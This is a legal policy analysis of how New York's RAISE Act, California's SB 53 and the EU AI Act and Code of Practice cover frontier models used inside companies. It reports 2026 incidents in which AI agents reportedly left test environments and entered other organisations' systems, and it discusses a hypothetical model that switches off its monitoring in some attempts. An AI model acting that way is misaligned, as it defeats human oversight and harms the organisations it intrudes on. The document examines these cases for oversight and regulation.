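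Much of the industry's opposition concerned differing state laws. NetChoice (2025), a trade association of internet companies, asked Hochul to veto the bill, predicting that conflicting state rules would create "an untenable compliance nightmare" with no effective gain in public safety. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that AI companies and startups were urging changes to bring the bill closer to SB 53. Leading the Future, a political action committee that favours AI development, ran advertisements against Bores, who was running for Congress. Its leaders called the bill an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws", as quoted in Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*.

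On the other side, parents described the original bill in Tech Oversight's *Parents Letter to Gov Hochul* (2025) as "minimalist guardrails" that only the very largest companies would have to respect. They emphasized its duties to test for extreme risks and report dangerous failures. The sponsors accepted the compromise. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted Senator Andrew Gounardes calling the law an "enormous win" and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed having similar legislation in two large states.

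The patchwork argument is stronger against conflicting rules on releasing models than against a rule on keeping records. California does not prohibit companies from keeping test results, so one archive could have satisfied both states. A better argument against the duty would have been the work it required. Tests of AI agents can run for hours on software that changes from week to week, and companies would have had to record all of it in enough detail to repeat the tests. Detailed records of weapons-related tests are also dangerous if stolen. These are reasons to limit or secure the records, but the amendment removed the duty entirely.

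### Where the new law differs from California's

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* calls the two states' frameworks and transparency reports identical. This is nearly right for frameworks. New York's section 1421 lists the same ten subjects as California's SB 53, but it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them, whereas SB 53 requires a description of how the developer "approaches" them. A framework that only promises a review before "extensive" internal use might therefore satisfy California's law but not New York's. The RAISE Act doesn't define how much detail is enough, so the requirement may first be tested when an official rejects a framework. Companies will probably publish one document for both states, so New York's wording could improve disclosure in California too.

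The two laws also differ in geographical reach. New York's applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) summarizes this too narrowly, as covering developers that make their models available in New York. A model that staff run in a Manhattan office is operating in the state even if no customer sees it, and Mintz (2026) accordingly reads the law as covering models used exclusively internally. The law does not cover a model developed and used entirely outside New York.

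As in California, the internal-use summary is due every three months, and the law leaves its content just as open. A California developer that wants a different schedule specifies one and informs the state, but in New York it must request one, and the schedule must be "agreed upon by the office". New York's office can therefore refuse a company that proposes to report once every two years. It can also use the request to ask what assessments the company plans to make, though the Act does not require the office to ask. DWT advises large developers to consider seeking an agreement for less frequent summaries, so the office can expect such requests.

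New York law is clearer about who can receive the summaries. The office may send them to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General, who brings the enforcement cases. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states use an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential reports securely. This is more practical for New York's office than it would be for an emergency agency, because the office is part of the Department of Financial Services.

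The public will not see the summaries, though the exemption is carelessly drafted. Under section 1422(6), the public records law does not apply to reports on internal use "pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A court would most likely treat this as a drafting error. Summaries that the office passes to another agency have a separate exemption.

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. A developer that instead follows an approved federal reporting standard must send New York copies of its federal reports when it files them.

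The faster deadline applies to a shorter list of events than S6953-B would have covered. The old bill included theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The new law uses California's four narrower categories. There would have been a serious argument for reporting an episode like the attack on Hugging Face under the old definition, but New York will now have much the same difficulty as California had.

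eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reports that Hochul had first proposed a 15-day deadline and a $1 million maximum penalty, so New York's negotiators did keep something. The final maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, against $1 million per violation in California. As in California, these penalties apply only to large developers and do not clearly cover a failure to retain a record. New York also has no counterpart to SB 53's protections for employees who work on catastrophic risk, which makes it less likely that officials will hear about missing records from inside.

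### A register of companies

Section 1428 has no counterpart in California. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. Internal use in the state is enough to trigger this. Under the New York State Senate's text, the statement must contain:

- the company's identity and every name under which it does business;
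- the address of its principal place of business and of each New York office;
- for a privately held company, everyone who owns 5% or more, and everyone who did so in the preceding five years;
- for a publicly traded company, anyone who owns 50% or more;
- three points of contact for questions from the government.

The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the reported information changes materially or "ownership of the frontier model" changes. Only that phrase suggests that the statement concerns a particular model. An official can learn from the statement who owned 5% of the company four years ago, but not how many unreleased models the company has. The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contacts' details.

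A company that fails to file, or does not correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. The Attorney General might also be able to seek the larger penalties by arguing that the statement is a document the Act requires the company to transmit.

The statutory list is a minimum, since section 1428(2) provides that the statement "shall contain all the information required by the office", in a form the office prescribes. The office could try to add a question about models to the form, such as how many frontier models the company uses internally and what it calls them. This might be the simplest way to get a model list in New York. Companies would probably object that a form about corporate identity is the wrong place for one, and a list of models would go out of date much faster than a list of owners.

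### The power to add duties by rule

The office has a stronger power under section 1429, which authorizes it to adopt rules to implement the Act "as needed". It may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would help safety and transparency. The examples are information after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing, and the delivery of frameworks to the office. DWT points out that California's law gives its agency no similarly broad power, and that New York's Department of Financial Services has actively regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade.

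The office could use this power to fill some of the gaps in the internal-use summary. A rule could require each summary to identify the models it covers, give the date of each assessment, and say so if the company made none. Such a rule would fall well within the power to implement section 1422, because it would only specify the contents of a document companies already have to send.

A rule that restored the test-record duty would be harder to defend. Section 1429 mentions reporting and publication but not retention, and the legislature removed a retention duty in the same act that created the rulemaking power. A company could cite that history in court. The office could answer that reporting an assessment properly includes keeping it for some years, because the office cannot check a summary if the company has deleted the assessment behind it. That argument seems plausible for the assessments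 but weaker for a full archive that would let third parties repeat every test.

### Implementation by late 2026

The office has had little time to prepare. Hochul proposed DIGIT in January 2026, and the industry group Tech:NYC (2026) praised the proposal as a "clear, consistent framework" for businesses. DIGIT got its first full-time employee only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Its registration portal opened on 10 November, less than two months before the deadline.

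According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), neither the law nor the state's announcement of the portal named any company that must register. In *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), Chip Dispatch expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be among them. The published list of companies should settle the question in 2027. Public accounts of the launch don't make clear whether the registration form requires more information than the statute lists. No guidance on the content of internal-use summaries, and no proposed rule under section 1429, had come to light by early December. If that remains so, companies will have to rely on the statute and their experience in California to prepare their first New York summaries, which are due in the spring on the default schedule.

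Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI safety unit on 17 November, led by Cristy Phillips, previously a special counsel in her office. EconoTimes reported that the unit will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws and was still hiring. A federal challenge could interrupt the unit's work. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and DWT considers the RAISE Act a likely target.

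Hochul has suggested that she wants to go further. In September she said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", Spangler reported. The examples in section 1429 all concern information, so a rule under that section could hardly require a kill switch, and she would probably need new legislation. Wilson (2026) reported in *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State* that Hochul indicated on 24 November that her next annual policy speech would return to the subject.

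## Whether EU law reaches a model used only inside the company

The California and New York statutes both mention internal use, but the EU's AI Act does not, and lawyers disagree about whether it applies to a model that a company never offers to anyone else. This question has to be settled before any question about the Code of Practice, because the Code is one way for a company to show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55, which contain the Act's main duties for general-purpose models. If the Act doesn't cover a model, those duties don't apply to it, and a signatory that ignores the Code for that model has at most broken its commitment to follow the Code, not the Act.

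Pistillo (2026) sets out the arguments for and against applying the Act to models used only inside a company in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a chapter of a legal commentary. Pistillo thinks the Act could cover a good deal of internal use but calls the question open.

### Systems and models

The Act regulates AI systems and AI models separately. A system is what people operate, and it combines a model with an interface, other software and often access to tools. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to providers "placing on the market or putting into service AI systems" and to those "placing on the market general-purpose AI models". A company can therefore bring a system under the Act by putting it into service, even without selling it. For models, the article refers only to placing them on the market.

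This matters for records because the documentation and risk assessment duties for frontier models fall on providers of models. The Act's heavier duties for systems mostly concern high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. If a court decided only that an internal coding assistant was a covered system, the company would have to keep few extra records. Companies therefore need to know whether using the system internally also makes the Act apply to the underlying model.

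### The case for coverage

The argument that it does has four steps:

1. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". A developer that gives engineers in its EU office an internal coding assistant seems to do exactly that.
2. The assistant is a system. Weights on a disk do nothing until the company connects them to an interface, computing power and, for more ambitious work, its code and training infrastructure.
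3. Under recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
4. The duties for models then apply as if the company had sold access to the model.

Kwon and Casper read the Act in much the same way. Almost any useful internal model runs inside some system, so the argument would cover nearly all of them.

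The third step is the weakest because it relies on a recital, which is part of an EU law's preamble. The EU's Court of Justice has held that recitals can help to interpret a rule but cannot override it. A company could object that internal use is plainly not the market transaction that Article 3(9) requires, and that recital 97 cannot turn it into one. The relevant sentence of the recital also makes most sense for products such as chatbots, where the company sells a system and never supplies the model separately. Still, that sentence covers systems "put into service" as well as those on the market, and Article 3(11) defines that phrase to include own use.

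Recital 97 goes on to exempt models that a company uses for "purely internal processes", provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This gives some support to the view that the Act covers internal use, because lawmakers would have had little reason to exempt certain internal uses if it covered none. However, frontier developers may not qualify for the exemption. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, it applies only if the model does not pose systemic risk. The invented company's base model is at twelve times the threshold of 10^25 operations above which the Act presumes such risk.

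A more direct argument does not rely on recital 97. The AI Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. The EU's deforestation regulation counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. If the term has the same meaning in the AI Act, a company could place a model on the market by giving it to its own staff. Pistillo finds this argument less persuasive because it would leave almost no difference between placing on the market and putting into service, which the Act treats separately.

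### The case against coverage

Those who argue that EU law does not reach internal models start from Article 2(1)(a), which includes "putting into service" for systems but not for models. The natural inference is that lawmakers left it out deliberately. Recital 97 also provides that the model duties apply "once" a company places the model on the market.

The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) is another obstacle, because it excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. A company that uses a model purely for research before any release can therefore argue that the model falls outside the definition, however much computing went into it. It can also argue that the Commission's point about systemic risk does not apply, since only general-purpose models can be classified as having systemic risk. Recital 97 narrows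 the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of such activities. Under that wording, a company could not make this argument if it also used the model to do its accounts or write code for a current product.

Pistillo replies that excluding internal models would be odd, because the Act would then cover internal systems built on weak, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones. This is a fair point about the Act's purpose. However, Van Eecke and Regenhardt, whom Pistillo cites, have described the duties for model providers as a "light" version of those for systems, so lawmakers may have intended to regulate models less strictly than systems.

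The wording of the research exemptions gives supporters of coverage a better reply. Articles 2(6) and 2(8) both refer to AI systems "or AI models" being put into service. If a model could come under the Act only by being placed on the market, there would be no need to mention putting models into service. The drafting may be loose, since both articles deal with systems and models together, but it makes the omission in Article 2(1)(a) look less deliberate.

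### The research exemptions

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company has "specifically developed and put into service" for scientific research and development as their "sole purpose". Few frontier models will qualify, because companies use them for many purposes. Recital 25 confirms that any other system remains subject to the Act even if researchers use it.

A model built only to do AI research is harder to classify. The Act does not define scientific research, but recital 25 distinguishes it from "product-oriented research". Pistillo suggests borrowing from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction based on the scale and purpose of the work. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant or a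 factory.

Applied to AI, this would exempt a model that researchers deliberately train to have a hidden flaw so they can study whether safety training removes it. It would not exempt a model that a company built to make its chips run more efficiently or to fix weaknesses in its current products. A model that launches training runs for the company's next product would clearly not be exempt.

The comparison has limits, as Pistillo acknowledges. Some scientific projects are very large, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and under the EU's data protection regulation, technological development and privately funded research count as scientific at any scale. Purpose is also an unreliable guide, because a discovery about how networks learn can be used to design next year's product. The words "AI systems or AI models" may also create a loophole. A company might put an ordinary general-purpose model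 into a system it built only for science, then claim the exemption for the system.

Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. This exemption concerns work done on a model, whereas Article 2(6) concerns models that do research. Article 2(8) may apply when the invented company fine-tunes a copy of its model on its source code and tests the result. Once that copy starts launching training runs for a different model, the company is using it, and the exemption no longer clearly applies.

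How long the exemption lasts depends on the disputed question of whether own use counts as putting a model into service. If it does, the exemption ends when staff start working with the model; otherwise it lasts until release, or indefinitely if there is no release. A company therefore cannot rely on Article 2(8) to prove that internal use is outside the Act without first showing that own use doesn't count. Even if own use does count, the end of testing may be hard to date. Engineers often test a coding model by giving it real work, and a trial with ten people can become everyday use by the whole department without anyone deciding that it should.

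### The Commission's guidelines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) support the view that EU law covers some internal use. They list nine examples of placing a model on the market. Eight involve making it available to outsiders, for instance through a cloud service or a mobile app. The ninth is internal use for work that is essential to something the company supplies to others or that affects people's rights in the EU.

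Some uses fit this example easily. An unreleased model that checks customers' messages for misuse is probably essential to the service, and one that ranks applicants for jobs in an EU office affects their rights. A model that drafts internal emails is not essential to a service and does not affect anyone's rights. Using a model for AI research is a less clear case. If AI writes most of a company's internal code, as it reportedly does at Anthropic, it is hard to call the AI inessential. But the company could answer that its current products would keep running without the model, or that its engineers could have written the code themselves, though more slowly.

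The Commission's earlier questions and answers include a separate rule for models with systemic risk, but the example in the guidelines does not. The Commission's position is therefore unclear for a frontier model that a company uses only for minor office tasks.

The guidelines' definition of a single model may matter more. The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which gives the model its general abilities, and that everything the provider later develops from that run is part of the same model. The invented company's base model, its assistant, the copy that refuses nothing and the copy that launches training runs would all be one model. Once the company offers the assistant in the EU, the Act covers that model. The company then has to assess the systemic risk of the internal copies too, and no one has to prove that internal use amounts to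 placing on the market.

The smaller distilled model probably belongs with them, though it probably falls outside SB 53. The guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where a model begins and ends, so they define "model" broadly. The hardest case for the Commission is thus a model from a new pre-training run, when nothing from that run is on sale in the EU.

The guidelines do not bind the courts. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the Commission will base its enforcement on them, but that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Act has no express rule that all descendants of a pre-training run are one model, so the Court could define a model differently.

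### Models released after a period of internal use

Suppose a company starts a new pre-training run in January, lets its staff use the model from June and releases it in the EU in December. However a court rules on internal use, the Act covers this model from December, and the duties then extend back to the earlier months.

The Code's safety chapter, which Pistillo quotes, commits signatories to assessing and reducing systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before release. Under its Measure 4.2, a signatory should continue developing or using a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. The company would therefore need to make that judgement by June. If it waited until December to consider the period of internal use, it might already have deleted the checkpoint its staff had used and be unable to test it.

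The Commission should learn of the model even sooner, because Article 52(1) requires a provider to notify it within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 operations. The Commission expects companies to estimate the total before the run starts and to notify it then if the estimate is over the threshold. The notification must include the estimate, to two significant figures, and the method used to make it. In the example, it would be due by about mid-January, eleven months before release.

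These duties are hard to reconcile with Article 2(8). The Act doesn't apply to development before release, yet it requires risk assessments during development. One possible explanation is that the Act doesn't regulate development itself but sets conditions for a company that wants to release the result. The company may test as it likes, but it cannot lawfully sell a model whose risks it failed to assess during development. This explains the risk assessments well, but it explains the notification less well, because the notification is due when there may be nothing to sell for almost a year. Still, a company that intends to do business in the EU has little reason to contest it.

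### Models the company never releases

If the company never releases the model, there is no later date on which the duties can begin. Whether EU law covers the model then depends on the argument about own use or on the Commission's example of essential internal processes.

Whether EU law applies also depends on where the company uses the model. Article 3(11) requires own use "in the Union", and the Commission's example probably requires a similar connection, since placing on the market means the EU market. A company meets the requirement if engineers in an EU office can use the model, but may not if it limits the model to staff in San Francisco.

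Article 2(1)(c) also covers systems outside the EU whose output is used inside it. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign company that runs an internal research system abroad and shares the results with its EU staff. But the provision applies to systems, so the duties for models would still depend on recital 97 or something like it. Code is also output, so one could argue that every product containing code from an internal model brings that model's output into the EU. That reading would stretch the provision a long way, and the Commission's guidelines do not suggest it.

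Cancelled releases are another problem. In the example, the company might notify the Commission in January, then find in November that the model behaves dangerously and decide not to release it. The Commission would know that the model existed, but if staff kept using it, the company could argue that it was no longer "to be placed on the EU market", the phrase in the Commission's FAQ on notification. If that argument succeeded, the Act would give the public the least protection from a model that the company itself considered too dangerous to sell.

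### The 2026 inquiries

These questions became practical in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. The Commission gained its power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models only on 2 August, days after the first reported case (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

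Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the incidents. The office judged these insufficient and sent requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced in October that the office had asked providers about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Virkkunen had just met the Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise the Commission. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the experts were concerned that many such incidents may go unreported.

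Some lawyers doubt that the Commission can act. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He considered it "a bit of a stretch" to claim that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. An unnamed Commission official replied, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

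Scannell's argument fits the text better. Article 2(1)(a) depends on what a provider does with a model, and a provider whose agent breaks into a company's servers has not supplied the agent to that company. Breaking in is also not the agent's intended purpose. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which describes a planned trial better than an escape.

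The official's position would also let a company test an unreleased model carelessly without any consequence under the Act, so long as nothing got out. But the official was speaking only about testing, which leaves room to enforce the Act when staff use an unreleased model for ordinary work, where the argument about own use is strongest.

The Commission may have a better theory. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On the guidelines' broad view of a model, this theory would be fairly straightforward if an escaped agent ran on a version of a model already on sale in the EU, because the duty to assess that model's risks would have applied on the day of the escape. If the agent ran on a model from a new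 pre-training run, the Commission would need a later release or the argument about own use. To choose between these theories, the AI Office has to know which pre-training run each agent's model came from, which it can learn only from the companies' records of lineage.

By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it was preparing to investigate both companies, possibly that month, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. A spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc. The Commission can fine either company up to 3% of its annual sales. A fined company could challenge the decision in the EU courts and ask them to rule on how far the Act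 covers internal testing.

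## The Model Report under the EU Code of Practice

When a company that has signed the Code releases a model with systemic risk in the EU, it has to give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the report's contents in Commitment 7 of the safety and security chapter. The company has to describe the model, present its test results and explain why it considers the risks acceptable. It does not have to submit a report for a model it never releases, but the report on a released model has to cover some of the model's use inside the company, including use in the months before release.

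### The model and its uses

Under Measure 7.1, a signatory describes the model's design, its training method and data, and how it differs from the company's other models on the market. The signatory also describes the model's capabilities, "propensities" and "affordances". Propensities are tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive. Affordances are what a model's setting allows it to do, which depends on its tools, computing power and how closely people supervise it. The report must also specify how the company intends the model to behave, including its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation) and the topics it should refuse.

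Measure 7.1 also covers internal use. The signatory must describe the model's past and expected uses, including any role in developing, overseeing or evaluating models. If staff started using a model in June and the company released it in December, the company must cover those six months of use in the Model Report but could omit them from SB 53's transparency report. The signatory must also describe the versions "made available on the market and/or used", and how their risks and safeguards differ. The glossary defines "use" as use by the signatory or other actors, so the description should include versions that only staff run. It need not include versions the company has already retired. If staff stopped using one checkpoint in September, the company should report what they used the model for but may not have to mention that checkpoint.

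Charnock and colleagues quote the provision on use and object that the Code does not specify what information about internal deployments a company should disclose. The objection is sound, because a company might satisfy the provision by writing "Staff used the model to write code and grade other models." Charnock and colleagues would also have companies disclose two figures that Measure 7.1 does not require: how long internal models work without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

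### Why the company considers the risk acceptable

Measure 7.2 requires "a detailed justification" for the company's conclusion that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The Code specifies four such risks that every signatory must consider:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

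Loss of control includes risks from a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models", so a company must treat internal AI research as relevant to the justification.

The justification relies on criteria that the company writes itself. For each specified risk, the company defines measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It then adds a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements and safeguards that fail. In the earlier example, a model completed 14 of the 20 stages of a simulated attack. If the company's next tier begins at 18 stages, the company has to explain why a gap of four stages is enough when better tools or more attempts could raise the score. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, such as a new version completing 17 stages.

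The signatory must describe how it decided to go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model, and whether outsiders influenced the decision. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that companies decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing without having to disclose these as decisions. Measure 7.2 partly answers this objection because a signatory must justify its safety margin and explain its decision, though only to the AI Office. It does not require companies to use the same risk tiers, so officials could receive thorough reports from two companies and still be unable to tell which accepted more risk.

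### Test results, samples and plans

Measure 7.3 covers the evidence in the report. A signatory must provide "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". It must describe the tasks, the scoring and the methods it used to bring out the model's full abilities. It must also compare scores across model versions and test settings and, where possible, with human performance.

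Under the Code, the company in the example would have to give the AI Office an account of the 20 stages and the score of 14, which SB 53 could let it delete. New York's repealed duty would have required a company only to keep such information, not to hand it over as a signatory to the Code must. The company still makes the first judgement about which results are relevant, and officials may never learn of a test it left out.

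Each relevant evaluation must come with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. For an AI agent, a sample might be the complete record of one attempt at a task, which the Code calls a trajectory. Five samples are enough to see what a test involves but not to find rare behaviour. Suppose a model tries to switch off its monitoring in 1% of attempts. The chance that at least one of five random samples shows this is:

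1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.049, or about 5%.

Officials would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it. The Code partly makes up for this. The signatory must include any trajectory that materially informs the understanding of a risk, even if the random draw didn't pick it, and the AI Office can demand "a sufficiently large number" of further random samples. But the company may not have noticed the rare attempts, and officials may have no reason to request more samples if the first five look harmless.

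The signatory must compare the risks the model poses with safeguards in place to the risks it poses when testers have brought out its full abilities. The signatory also describes its safety measures and their limits, the attackers its security should withstand, and the access and resources it gave internal and external testers.

Under Measure 7.3, the signatory also outlines how it plans to develop the model over the coming six months, including the techniques and resources it will use and how other AI models will contribute. It describes how future versions and more advanced models may differ from its current ones, and what new safeguards it plans for them. Officials may therefore learn about a successor while it is still in training. However, the description can be brief, and according to the Code's recitals, such plans are subject to change.

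### Outside evaluators and wider changes in risk

Under Measure 7.4, a signatory includes in its Model Report any available reports from independent evaluators and outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. The Code normally requires independent evaluation before release. A signatory can go without it if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. Either way, it must justify the omission in the Model Report. If it found evaluators, it must explain why it chose them.

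The Code suggests 20 business days for a public call for evaluators and at least 20 more for most kinds of testing. A company that follows both has to start about two months before release, when its staff may already be using the model. After release, it generally has to give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. It has no such duty for a more capable version that only its staff use.

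Measure 7.5 concerns developments that change the risks more widely. Samwald and colleagues give examples such as a new way of improving capabilities, a much more efficient model design, or written reasoning that people find harder to follow. Their examples do not include AI that speeds up a company's own research, but the measure covers material changes that result from "use of the model". A signatory whose internal models had sharply accelerated its work would therefore probably have to report this if it affected how companies should manage risk.

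### Which versions make up "the model"

How much of this applies to internal versions depends on the glossary's definition of "model". Under that definition, one model can have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, and the context determines which of them a provision covers. For assessing and reducing risk, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced versions, the matching versions with few or no safeguards, and versions "used widely". The glossary defines a list introduced by "including" as a minimum, so other versions can count too.

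Suppose the invented company releases its assistant in the EU and keeps its other versions for internal use:

| Version | Part of "the model"? | What the Model Report should cover |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant on sale | Yes | Its uses, safeguards, risks and test results |
| Copy that refuses nothing | Yes, if the assistant is among the most advanced versions | What the model can do without safeguards, and how the copy's risks differ |
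| Copy fine-tuned on the company's code | Yes, if it is among the most advanced or widely used versions | Its purpose, and how its risks and safeguards differ |
| The same copy with permission to start training runs | Probably, because the permission adds to the risk of losing control | The same points, and its use in developing other models |
| Smaller distilled model | Unclear, because the glossary does not mention distillation | If it counts, its uses and how its risks differ |
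| Old checkpoint that nobody runs | Probably not | Probably nothing |

If only a dozen engineers use the copy that can start training runs, SB 53's review before extensive internal use might not apply to it. The copy might not be "used widely" under the Code either, but a version also counts under the Code if it is among the most advanced or contributes to the overall risk.

The Code's testing rules require evaluators to test a model with tools and surrounding software that match those the signatory plans or is considering for it. If the signatory intends to connect a version to its training infrastructure, it would have to test with equivalent access and report the results, even if it had already tested the assistant without such tools.

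However, the definition lets a company describe versions in aggregate. Because "model" can mean several versions together, the company can report that staff used "the model" to write training code without identifying the version. Measure 7.1 requires "a description of the model versions", but not a name, date, computing total or parent checkpoint for each. A company with forty internal versions could plausibly sort them into three groups and describe each group, provided the versions in a group have similar risks and safeguards. The duty to compare scores across versions does not clearly oblige the company to run every test on all forty.

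The AI Office could object to a grouping that hides an important difference, but only if it knows about the difference. Signatories accept that officials should read the Code in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and that the level of detail should be proportionate to the risk. On that basis, the copy that starts training runs should have its own description, while one sentence might be enough for twenty copies that draft emails. A company may also write one Model Report for several models if its risk assessment of one cannot be understood without the others, which could make it harder still to match each test to a version.

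OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how OpenAI meets the Code and SB 53, covers internal use more narrowly than the Code does. OpenAI applies its risk processes to the models it offers to outsiders, but to internal models only "in some cases" and only for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. The Code's definition also covers an internal version without safeguards that an employee could misuse to plan a biological attack.

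### Delivery and updates

The AI Office must have access to the Model Report by the time the company places the model on the market. The company cannot redact the report unless national security law requires it. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must provide an interim report without delay. For example, if the company releases its model on Tuesday 1 December 2026, the extended deadline is 22 December, ignoring public holidays.

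The interim report contains only the information required by Measures 7.2 and 7.5, so the company can leave out the test results and the description of internal use. Officials could have the company's argument that the risks are acceptable, but not the evidence for it, for three weeks while customers are already using the model.

After release, the timetable depends on what changes:

| Situation | When the company must update the report |
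|---|---|
| It deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines the justification, and offers the changed model on the market | Before the change reaches the market |
| Something else undermines the justification, such as a serious incident or a change in internal use | Within "a reasonable amount of time" after the company becomes aware of it |
| The model is among the company's most capable on the market | At least every six months, with exceptions |

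A company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues list further training, additional tools and new uses among the possible grounds. If the company gives an internal copy permission to start training runs in February, it may therefore have to update its report even though customers see no change. The Code requires the company to judge the risks acceptable before proceeding, so it should assess them before staff begin using the permission, but it may finish updating the report afterwards.

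The company must give the AI Office each updated report within five business days of confirming it. A report is confirmed once it has the necessary internal approvals, so a slow approval process delays delivery. Each update includes a changelog that explains what changed and why, and gives the date and a version number for the report rather than for a model checkpoint.

In the example, the first six-monthly update would be due around June 2027. The company can skip it in any of these cases:

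- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the company last delivered the report or an update;
- the company will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the company has identified.

The last exception requires a reference model that the company knows well and has no reason to consider unsafe. The reference model must either have been through a full risk assessment and have a Model Report, or have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. The company must show that the newer model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that add no material risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the newer model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would materially increase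 the risk. These comparisons apply to single versions, so a reassuring comparison between two products on sale does not show that an internal copy with more tools is equally safe.

OpenAI's framework is looser than the Code about six-monthly updates. OpenAI promises to "determine whether to update" its reports every six months, and considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not "materially changed". The Code's first exception depends on more than capabilities and does not include the word "materially". If OpenAI gave an internal version new permissions without improving its abilities, the model's affordances would have changed, so the Code's first exception would not apply, though OpenAI's might. OpenAI separately promises an update if new uses or integrations materially increase risk, so the difference matters most when the company considers the added risk small.

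According to the European Commission, companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance with the Act. The Commission also promised to be somewhat patient with signatories during the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026.

### Signatories and non-signatories

In September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has the same Model Report commitments as the others but must show by other means that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

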